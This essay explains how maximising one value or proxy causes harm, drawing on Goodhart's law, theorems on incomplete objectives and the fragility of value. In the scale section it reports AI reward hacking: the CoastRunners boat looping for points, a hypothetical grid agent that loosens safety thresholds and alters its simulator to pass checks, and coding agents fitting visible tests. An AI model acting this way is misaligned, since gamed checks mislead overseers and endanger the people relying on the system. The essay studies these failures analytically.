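# Why maximising a single value such as energy, computation or wisdom can do harm

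## What it means to maximise a single value

To maximise a value is to choose, at every decision, whichever option yields the most of it. A person, an institution or a machine that maximises one good thing can wreck other things that matter as much or more. Writers still illustrate this problem with the Greek myth of Midas, a king of Phrygia who asked the god Dionysus to turn whatever he touched into gold and soon regretted it. The same worry applies to energy, computation and wisdom, though they sound safer than gold because it is hard to imagine having too much of them.

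The Roman poet Ovid tells the story in a passage that Theoi's *Midas*, an online collection of the classical sources, prints in translation. Midas tries the gift on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth and an apple, and each success delights him. But when he sits down to a meal, bread hardens in his hand and wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. He is "rich and wretched" until he begs the god to take the gift back, and the god sends him to wash it off at the source of a river. Two details carry over to modern cases. The god granted exactly what Midas had asked for, so the harm did not come from a malfunction. The first results were also good, and the trouble began only when Midas tried to eat, which he had not been thinking about when he made his wish.

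### Ends, means and measures

Suppose a town council judges every decision only by how much electricity the town's power stations generate in a year. The council has good reasons at first, because the town has blackouts, cold houses and a clinic whose vaccines spoil.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes how asking why something is good leads to a chain of further questions. If asked why it is good to help people in need, someone may answer that helping satisfies their needs. If asked what is good about that, they may answer that it brings those people pleasure. Eventually they have to say that something is just good. That thing has *final value*, meaning it is good for its own sake. Things earlier in the chain have *instrumental value* because they help to get something else. For example, electricity is good because it keeps vaccines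 cold, and cold vaccines are good because they keep children healthy. Most people would stop asking at about that point.

Philosophers disagree about what is good for its own sake. Hedonists accept only pleasure, but most others have had longer lists. One of the longest, by William Frankena, includes life, health, knowledge, wisdom, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and many other things, but not energy or computation. Anyone who proposes to maximise either of those therefore needs to explain what it is for, or why Frankena should have included it. A thing can be both useful and good for its own sake. Christine Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value as an end because of its part in their lives. People in a town could come to value an old dam in this way, but it is harder to value each additional megawatt-hour like that.

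In *Politics*, Aristotle explained why confusing a means with an end removes the natural stopping point. A household needs only as much money as living well requires, but someone who takes money itself as the purpose has no such limit, because people pursue their ends "to the uttermost". Aristotle cites Midas, who in his version dies of hunger, to argue against the view that riches are only a quantity of coin. The council has made a similar mistake. It pursues electricity itself rather than the light and refrigerated vaccines the town needs it for, so it will never know when it has enough power stations.

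The *objective* is the quantity that an agent, such as a person, council, company or computer program, works to increase. A *proxy* is a quantity that someone pursues or measures in place of what they really want. Annual generation is both the council's objective and a proxy for a decent life in the town, which can't be measured directly. In AI training, the reward is the score that a system learns to raise by trial and error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that the reward is usually best seen as a proxy, because the real task is too complex to write down in full.

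### Maximising and its milder relatives

A *maximiser* always picks the option with the highest score on its objective. A council that maximises electricity adopts whichever plan it has found that would produce the most, and no other consideration affects the choice, however small the difference in output. If one plan would generate 500,000 megawatt-hours a year and keep the town's only park, and another would generate 500,001 and build over it, the council must build over the park. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of the effective altruism movement, which aims to do as much good as possible, writes in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that maximising X means "putting everything else aside for X".

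People often say "maximise" when they mean something milder. A councillor can value electricity above anything else in the budget and still refuse to give up the park for one megawatt-hour, because she would want more electricity than that in return. If she always chooses the plan with the highest weighted total of power, parkland and quiet, she is still maximising, but her objective is broader than a single value. Another councillor may only want an improvement, such as a tenth more power than last year, enough to end the blackouts. Many plans would achieve that, and he can choose among them on other grounds.

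Someone can want the most of a thing and still accept limits on getting it. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes two people who each choose a lesser option over a better one. Suzy is a *satisficer*: she accepts any option that is good enough, because it gets her what she really wants. Mary wants as much as she can get, but she stops where getting more would mean sacrificing something of another kind, such as someone's rights. On the council, Mary would look for the plan that generates the most among those that take nobody's house. Such a condition, which an option must meet before anyone considers its score, is a *constraint*. Suzy and Mary may vote the same way for years, but if the family sells the house and moves out, Mary will want to build on the land at once and Suzy will see no need.

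Agents with the same objective can differ in how hard they search for ways to meet it. One electricity-maximising council might meet once a year to compare three proposals from local engineers. Another might run a planning system that tries every combination of plots of land, bylaws and contracts. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely an agent searches for higher scores, and the second council applies far more of it. For a fixed objective, Karwowski and colleagues express this pressure as a number between 0 and 1. Near 0 the agent acts almost at random, and near 1 it almost always takes the action with the highest expected score.

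### Three faults in a maximising rule

The simplest fault is that the rule leaves something out. To raise output, the council dams the river and floods a valley where people walked and fished. The generation figures are accurate, and the electricity is useful. But the valley was an *omitted value*, something people cared about that the objective did not include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes Midas's wish as an "incomplete" statement of what he wanted, and proves that under certain conditions any incomplete goal eventually leads to unlimited losses.

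A rule can also fail because its measure stops tracking the value. Suppose the official figure counts all the electricity the turbines generate. The council can then use the town's power to pump water up to a reservoir, let it run down through the turbines, and pump it up again. The pumps use more electricity than the turbines generate, yet every round trip adds to the annual total. The official figure reaches a record while the town has less electricity to use than before. This is *proxy failure*, in which pursuing a proxy harms the thing it stood for. Goodhart's law describes the wider tendency of measures to become unreliable once people aim at them. This failure can occur even if the rule omits no other value, since a resident who cared only about usable electricity would still object to the pumps.

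Maximising a value may do harm even when the value is the right one, such as the good of everyone. Karnofsky's examples are honesty and promises. A person determined to do the most good may mislead donors whenever that would raise more for the best charity, and may break a promise whenever a better use of the time turns up. Likewise, a council that maximised the good of the whole town, and no longer only its electricity, could assure a family that its house is safe and then take the house once doing so would produce more good overall. Karnofsky expects a community to be full of deception even if only a fifth of its members reason this way, because their conduct also makes honesty less rewarding for everyone else.

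This may not be a separate fault. If honesty matters, it belongs in the objective, and if broken promises do damage, a competent maximiser would count that damage. Karnofsky has two replies. The first is that honesty seems good in itself as well as useful, but this half concedes the point, because it looks like a case for a longer list of values. The second reply is better. Even if a goal is right, spreading the aim of maximising it can make things worse by the goal's own standard, because the people who take it up will rely on calculations that nobody can do reliably. Moderation also has drawbacks. In the interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, Ord warns that extreme moral theories can lead people to do things that are actually wrong, but adds that such theories are less likely to carry the prejudices of their time.

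The right repair depends on the fault. A council that forgot the valley needs to count more things. A council that pumps water in circles needs a better meter, because counting more things won't fix the one it has. If maximising itself is to blame, even a complete list and perfect meters would not solve the problem, and the council would have to search less hard or settle for less than the maximum. A single rule can also have several of these faults at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell read the Midas story as a wish that left out food, while Aristotle reads it as coin standing in for wealth, and both readings fit.

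### Why scale matters

A poor goal often does some good when whoever pursues it has limited ability. The council's first new power station lights the streets, warms the houses, keeps vaccines cold and brings work. In a town with blackouts, many changes that raise generation also help most other things, and even a council of modest ability will find them because they are cheap and readily available. As the council uses them up, more and more of the remaining ways to raise generation take from something else, such as the park, the river or the school budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar pattern in a system that ranks online content for its users. The designer cares about four things and tells the system to pursue two of them. The total benefit rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly.

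It is common, but not inevitable, for the true reward to fall when a proxy is optimised too hard. Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small artificial decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and paired the true reward in each with proxies that ranged from close copies to nearly unrelated scores. As they increased the optimisation pressure on the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimising as hard as possible ended no worse than stopping early. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated their problems and proxies, so it is a poor guide to how often a real council would run into this problem.

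A strong agent also finds options that nobody had in mind when setting the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a well-known case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to raise its game score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish the course, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The trick depended on precise timing, so a less capable program would not have benefited from it.

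*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity company that puts a coding agent in charge of the software that runs its grid. The company rewards the agent for having few outages and for passing periodic safety simulations. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it was, and one that acts at random causes minor problems at worst, because it takes some competence to write a change the company would accept. A very capable agent notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The paper attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". The company could forbid these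 two changes once it knew about them, but it could not list every such change in advance.

Evidence from real coding agents complicates this picture. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long programming tasks, compares how well each agent's program does on tests the agent can see with how well it does on hidden ones. A large gap suggests that the agent wrote the program to pass the visible tests and neglected the actual task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest still had one. One explanation is that stronger models are better at searching, which makes a flawed target more dangerous, but also better at understanding what the person who set the target wanted, which can make the flaw matter less. The grid agent and the boat use only the first ability. Greater strength therefore makes a poor goal worse only to the extent that the agent follows the goal literally.

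The essay *Beware the Variable-Maximizers* also argues that most people who push for a single value are safe for now because they meet enough opposition. The electricity council is constrained by a budget, a court that hears objections, a town downstream that wants its share of the river, and an election every few years. It may therefore never get beyond the useful power stations, however single-minded its rule.

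## What happens to the values a goal leaves out

Opposition of that kind can fail, and an agent that faces no opposition has no reason to spare anything its objective leaves out. Writers on AI have long suspected that people could lose nearly everything they care about as a result, and several have since tried to prove it.

### The fragility thesis

The suspicion that leaving out even one value can ruin the outcome got its usual name from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. To support his view that getting most of them right is not enough, he imagines minds that have nearly all of them. A mind that lacked only boredom might find the best experience and replay it forever. A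 mind that wanted all the right feelings but did not care whether they were true would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. An agent that valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such an agent is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind need not find endless repetition worthless, because human boredom is a quirk of our evolution. An efficient agent explores until exploring is no longer useful, then repeats the best thing it has found, and nothing in that procedure makes it value novelty for its own sake. This answers the objection that intelligence alone would prevent endless repetition, but it doesn't establish his thesis about omitted values. He concedes that only some omissions would be fatal and gives no rule for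 identifying them. His example of a universe tiled with paperclips adds little support, because a passion for paperclips is nothing like human values with one missing.

### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled part of this worry mathematically. They describe the world by a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), where each number is the amount of one attribute that people value. For the electricity council, these might be power, parkland, fish and quiet. People's utility, U(s), rises when any attribute increases and the others stay the same. Limited resources make some lists impossible. They write this limit as C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute because more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

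The agent's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of them. The agent changes the world step by step from a starting state, stays within the resource limit, and maximises its objective in the long run. The model includes no other assumptions about the path the agent takes.

According to the first theorem, if the world settles at a final state s\*, the agent leaves every omitted attribute k at its minimum value, bₖ, so s\*ₖ = bₖ.

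Suppose the council has reached its final state, with the highest possible score, and some of the park is still there. Removing a small amount of park, ε, would free enough resources to produce at least a small amount of extra electricity, δ. However small δ is, this would raise the score, because the objective includes electricity but not parkland. That contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible, so no park can be left.

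In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal version of the same idea, that a system optimising only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". But an extreme value need not be terrible. If the floor for parkland is a pleasant small park, the town may be no worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that their result on floors does not by itself show any harm.

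Their theorem on unlimited loss needs a further condition, *compactness*. For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give people at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or fall below u. The theorem states that compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective of this kind and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that pursuing the objective eventually brings utility down to u or less whenever the floor bₖ is below B. Under compactness, pursuing such an objective can therefore bring utility as low as you like, provided that the floor is low enough.

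The proof uses the exchange again. Among the states that give people at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest score on the objective. If the floor leaves room, trading a little of that state's omitted attribute for a little of a counted one raises the score further. The highest possible score therefore lies outside this set of states, and an agent that keeps approaching that score must eventually leave the set.

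### A ranking system for content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to their content-ranking example. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The ranking begins in chronological or random order, so diversity and well-being start high. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

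The numbers below show one possible path under those formulas, where no attribute can fall below zero. Each state lists revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, in that order.

| State | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective rises with each row of the table. Utility rises to 20, the maximum possible with these resources, and then falls below its starting value. The last step is the worst trade, because the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, to raise the objective by 0.14.

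Moving resources from one attribute to another helps at first and later does harm because returns diminish. The limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so adding a unit of an attribute takes more resources when there is already a lot of it. At the start, the resources that support a little diversity would produce about seven times as much revenue, so moving them is a good idea. At (7, 7, 1, 1) they would produce only about a seventh as much, but the system still moves them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility that an attribute yields per unit of resource its *sensitivity*. They prove that if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, then compactness holds, given some technical conditions on U and C.

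The result also depends on how much the designers leave out. In this illustration, an objective that includes only one of the four attributes ends at 10, an objective with any two ends at 14.14, and an objective with three ends at 17.32, which is better than the start.

All of these endings still have some value, because in a sum a large amount of one good can make up for the lack of another. Yudkowsky's claim that one missing value can ruin all the rest requires values to combine in some other way. If utility were the product of the four attributes, it would start at 49, rise to 625, fall back to 49, and then drop to zero. His example of discoveries that nobody is conscious of fits a product fairly well, since more discoveries do not help if nobody is there to experience them. Parks and electricity seem to combine more like a sum. How fragile value is therefore depends partly on which goods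 can replace which others, an ethical question that the model leaves open.

### Losses without a limit

The loss in the ranking system is limited because its attributes can't fall below zero. In another example, they can keep falling. Utility is again the sum of four attributes, but the constraint is now that exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) is at most 4. All four attributes start at zero, so the sum of the exponentials is already exactly 4, and the agent maximises only the first attribute.

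| Floor on the other three | First attribute at the end | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.06 | −1.94 |
| −3 | 1.35 | −7.65 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −28.61 |
| −100 | 1.39 | −298.61 |

With floors at −3, the agent gains 1.35 on the attribute it cares about, while people's total utility falls by 7.65. That attribute can never pass 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, however much the agent takes from the others. When the floors drop from −10 to −100, the agent takes another 270 units from the other attributes and gains less than one ten-thousandth of a unit on its own. Total utility falls from the first step because the starting state is already the best one available.

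Compactness is easy to check in this case. No attribute can exceed 1.39, so in any state with utility of at least u, each attribute must be above about u − 4.16. This means no attribute can keep falling indefinitely without taking utility below u.

### What the proofs take for granted

One can reasonably ask whether anything in the world resembles an attribute at −100, and Neth thinks too much depends on the answer. In his example people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and together they are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0). This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the agent began at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it began at (2, 2). In the second case people are slightly better off than if the agent had done nothing, although they could have had 6.64. Compactness holds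 in both cases, so it can't explain why one ends in harm and the other in benefit.

He also objects that the compactness condition excludes too many cases. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, because every possible state is then at least as good as that limit, and the set of possible states has no lower bound. If someone rescales the utility of happiness and beauty along an S-shaped curve, so that it runs from 0 to 1, the condition fails even though the ranking of states stays the same and the happiness maximiser makes the same mistake as before.

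Neth proposes a replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. By the theorem on floors, the agent will drive that attribute to its floor, so it will leave things worse than it found them. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Perhaps the department would be better off publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers makes up for none of them being significant. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, so people who doubt that value comes in exact amounts can accept it.

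Actual Balance assumes much of what it helps to prove, since it takes for granted that losing the attribute would be worse than the status quo. I still think it is an improvement, because it focuses the disagreement on the right question, which is whether people could do without what the goal omits.

In the ranking example, the condition is stricter than necessary. Losing both diversity and community well-being always makes things worse, but losing well-being alone may not. A system with no community well-being and 5.77 of everything else would have a utility of 17.32, above the starting 16.

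Some omissions do no harm. Neth gives a case in which the limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the agent maximises y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. Unlike in the ranking system, this exchange rate never worsens, so utility keeps rising as x, the omitted attribute, falls to its minimum.

The model also holds resources fixed, while people who want more energy or computation usually expect resources to grow. If the ranking system's limit rises from 100 to 400, it ends at (14.14, 14.14, 0, 0), with a utility of 28.28, which is higher than any utility possible under the old limit. Diversity and well-being are still at zero, but there is enough revenue and engagement to make up for their loss. Growth helps much less in the exponential illustration. With floors at −3, the limit would have to rise from 4 to about 8,100 just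 to restore utility to its starting level.

The exchange argument also assumes that every attribute competes for resources with the ones the agent counts, but many values support one another. A comment on the forum post *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it, and good things can be by-products too. If users leave a site when its community turns nasty, a system that maximises revenue will keep some well-being, but only as much as revenue requires. A council that maximises electricity needs healthy engineers and may run an excellent clinic for them, but it gains no electricity by treating retired people.

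According to the same comment, leaving out an instrumental value makes no difference, since nobody wanted it for its own sake. This seems right for an agent that has the correct final values. An agent that aimed at children's health would keep vaccine refrigerators powered even if its goal didn't mention electricity. The danger is in omitting final values, and people often disagree about which of their values are final.

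Both theorems describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. An agent that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5), or whose designers changed its goal at that point, would have done only good. Neth recalls the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before proxies fail.

### Goals that mention everything

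Including every attribute in a goal may not be enough. Neth notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study only goals that leave some attributes out, but a goal can also cover every attribute and combine them with too simple a formula. For example, someone who does not know how much more one attribute matters than another might simply add them up.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that include every attribute and always favour more of each, but weigh the attributes against one another differently from the way people do. It proves that such a goal can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst state on the frontier, which is the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. In its example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One state on the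 frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some goal that values both would lead the agent to choose that state.

An objective that includes every attribute can still do worse than one that leaves some out, if its weights are wrong. Suppose the ranking system's objective includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others. The system ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a utility of 12.81, which is worse than the 14.14 it reached when its objective left out diversity and well-being. But crude weights can also be fairly harmless. If people cared three times as much about well-being as about each of the other attributes, and the designers counted all four equally, the system would achieve a utility of 30 out of a possible 34.6.

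Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a goal has to be when it is a score for each possible state of the world. In their model, people score each state between 0 and 1, and researchers train an agent until its scores differ from people's on at most a set fraction of the states. A goal is catastrophic if, as optimisation pressure grows without limit, the expected value to people falls to the value of the worst state. If people give no state a score of 1, a catastrophic goal can meet the researchers' standard if and only if the standard allows the agent's score to differ on at least one state.

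That threshold is a single state. If β is any smaller, the agent's scores must match people's exactly. If it is any larger, the agent can score one state wrongly, and it might give the worst state the top score. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
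| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three settings out of four, but maximising its scores will still crash the trains. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and twenty have over a million. Even with ten, the researchers would need an error rate below 0.1 per cent to rule out such a failure. More errors are tolerable if people regard several states as perfect, because the agent might settle in one of those unless its goal is wrong about them all. For a world that varies continuously, the paper proves that no error rate above zero is low enough, because a goal can match people's values almost everywhere and still give its highest scores to a tiny region around the worst point.

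### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist among those that meet the standard, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one. That would require knowing how probable each goal is, which their model does not include. They call the spiked goal "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural goals that meet a strict standard to suit people well.

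A more ordinary mistake can do similar damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward, M, by reaching a final goal. The agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more, so its average reward is low. The designers' proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for an intermediate stage, which is useful only for reaching the goal. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at that stage forever, collecting M/20 at every step. The designers valued the final goal correctly, but they also gave a little credit to a means, as people do when they start to treat electricity as slightly good in itself. This error is much more believable than a spike, though the example depends on the final goal being rare and the stage before it being easy to occupy.

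Marklund and colleagues make the most direct attempt to show that catastrophe is the normal result. They derive a lower bound of D/p bits on the information about people's preferences that a fixed goal must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. Here p is the highest probability that any single outcome has of being attainable, and D grows with the gap between a safe result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with full competence. Designers have to specify many safe outcomes, because most of those they might name will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

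How alarming the bound is depends on the numbers put into it. Suppose that outcomes score between 0 and 1, a safe result is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The formula then gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The figure becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer or vastly harder to reach than assumed here.

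The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than that. Someone who objects to flooding one valley will probably object to flooding the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into clusters, where an agent that knows the value of one member knows the value of all of them. They argue that the bound stays just as high, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. A large cluster should usually be easier to reach than any particular outcome in it, because any member will do, and the easier the cluster is to reach, the less the designers have to specify.

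## When the measure and the value come apart

Even a goal that names everything people care about can mislead an agent, because the agent has to work from measurements. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Suppose that the amount of money in bank accounts and the amount people spend have risen and fallen together for years. If a central bank limits those accounts to restrain spending, lenders will offer credit in forms that the central bank does not count, and the two figures will stop moving together.

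Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember but too strong. A measure can stay useful after people start aiming at it, and how much less useful it becomes depends on why it was already inaccurate.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from the value it stands for, and these often occur together. One is *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose the town council wants to build wind turbines and uses wind speed to estimate how much electricity each site would produce. It measures the wind at fifty sites for a week and picks the site with the highest reading. That site is probably windy, but it probably also had an unusually windy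 week, so it will tend to produce less electricity than the council expected.

The *extremal* kind occurs when the search reaches conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the value no longer holds. Stronger wind means more electricity on ordinary days, but operators shut turbines down in storms to protect them. A council that built turbines where the coast's gusts are strongest could find that they are often shut down.

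In *causal* Goodhart, the council's own action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is building so many windmills in one area that they change the wind there and make the old readings useless. The council that pumped water in circles made a cruder version of this mistake by raising the generation figure without producing usable electricity.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. For example, a landowner who hopes to rent a field to the council may put the wind gauge on the field's only windy ridge.

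If the only error is regressional, the council should still choose the site with the highest reading, because it has no better guide. With the other three kinds of error, a site with a moderately high reading may be a better choice. Regressional error is also the only unavoidable kind, because it affects every inexact measure.

### A bounty on rat tails

The usual example of adversarial failure is the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "supposed" event. A similar episode in Hanoi, then under French rule, is much better documented. The historian Michael Vann describes in Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* how he pieced it together from colonial archives in Aix, collections in Paris and several research trips to Hanoi.

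The French administration in Hanoi wanted fewer rats because rats carried plague. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives the official count for 21 June 1902 as 20,112 dead rats. Officials also offered the public one cent for each rat tail brought to the municipal office. They asked for tails because they did not want to dispose of so many corpses, but people could cut off a tail without killing the rat. According to Vann's history, officials began to notice live rats without tails, and learned that people were breeding rats for the bounty.

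Hunters who cut off a rat's tail and let it go protected their future income, because the rat could still produce young whose tails would earn more bounties. The administration had chosen tails as a cheaper form of proof, which let people collect the reward without killing rats. The surviving records are disorganised and incomplete, so nobody knows what share of the tails came from bred or released rats, or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty.

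### Why the winner disappoints

Rat catchers had a motive to mislead. But a measure can overrate the winner even when nobody is cheating, and a small amount of algebra shows by how much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + X

Suppose the council is comparing proposals for power stations. G is the true value of a proposal, M is the engineers' estimate of it, and X is the error in that estimate. Across all the proposals, G and X each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They are also independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

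One proposal has an estimate of 4. How good should the council expect it to be? G and X have the same distribution and contribute to the estimate in the same way, so on average they must account for equal shares of it. The two shares add up to 4, so the expected true value is 2 and the expected error is also 2. If the variances differ, the goal's share changes in proportion:

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

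The table shows what happens on average if the council always picks the proposal with the highest estimate.

| Proposals compared | Estimate for the winner | True value of the winner | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winning proposal is only half as good as estimated, and the council usually misses the best one. But each wider search still finds a better power station, so the council has no reason to stop while searching takes few resources. It should halve the estimates before making any promises.

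As the council raises its cut-off, the estimates become less useful for telling the leading proposals apart, because the correlation between estimate and true value among the proposals that pass shrinks towards zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the true value keeps rising even so.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal and the error have covariance c, the expected true value for an estimate M is M × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c). They prove that selection keeps helping as long as the goal varies more than the error does. Without that condition, even bell-shaped errors can do harm. Suppose the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, perhaps because the people with the worst proposals exaggerate the most. The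 expected true value is then −1 for an estimate of 4, and it falls further as the estimate rises.

### When a few errors are enormous

A normal distribution suits errors that come from many small mistakes, such as slightly wrong prices for steel and labour. Under it, an error above 8 is about fifty billion times rarer than one above 4. But engineers also misplace decimal points, which can make a proposal look ten times as good as it is. An error distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. For example, in a power law where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−2.5, an error above 2x is only about six times rarer than one above x.

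El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that further selection can become harmful when the error in the estimates has a heavy tail. In one of their cases, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. The next table applies their formulas to errors of at least 0.1 that exceed x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5. Across all proposals, the correlation between estimate and true value is 0.89, which most people would consider excellent.

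| Proposals the council keeps | Their average true value |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.50 |
| Top 66% by estimate | 0.66 |
| Top 11% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.5% | 0.71 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.64 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.52 |

Moderate selection works very well, because a worthless proposal rarely gets a good estimate. To reach an estimate of 1.1, a perfect proposal needs an error of only 0.1, the smallest possible, while a worthless one needs an error of 1.1, which happens about once in 400 times. To reach an estimate of 10, the perfect proposal needs an error of 9 and the worthless one an error of 10, which are almost equally likely. A council that accepts only the very highest estimates is therefore selecting for large errors, such as misplaced decimal points, and the proposals it picks are hardly better than a random handful.

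El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for when to stop. If the correlation is ρ, the council should be wary of keeping a smaller share of proposals than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that share is nearly half, and the council would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. The rule is very cautious. Under it, the council in the table above would stop at the top 52%, although true value keeps rising until about the top tenth.

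The result depends on how the error's tail compares with the goal's. When the error has an exponential tail, which is thinner than a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the true value levels off and stays there. When the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes more reliable at its highest values. If a few proposals really are a thousand times better than the rest, and no error is that large, then a proposal with an extremely high estimate is probably one of those few.

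As long as the error is independent of the goal, too much selection can at worst undo the gains from earlier selection. The average in the table falls back towards 0.50, the value of a proposal picked at random, and never goes below it. For selection to do worse than a random pick, large errors must be linked to bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Maximising the measure then makes the true value fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example in which worse options tend to have larger errors and the true value falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. Heavy tails are therefore only part of the explanation, and how errors are related to bad options can matter just as much.

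Such links seem likely wherever a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that adjusts what it shows a user over 100 rounds. The designers' measure underestimates how far the user's tastes will shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure correlates with the user's real satisfaction at 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, gives a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available version gives 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about actual recommenders.

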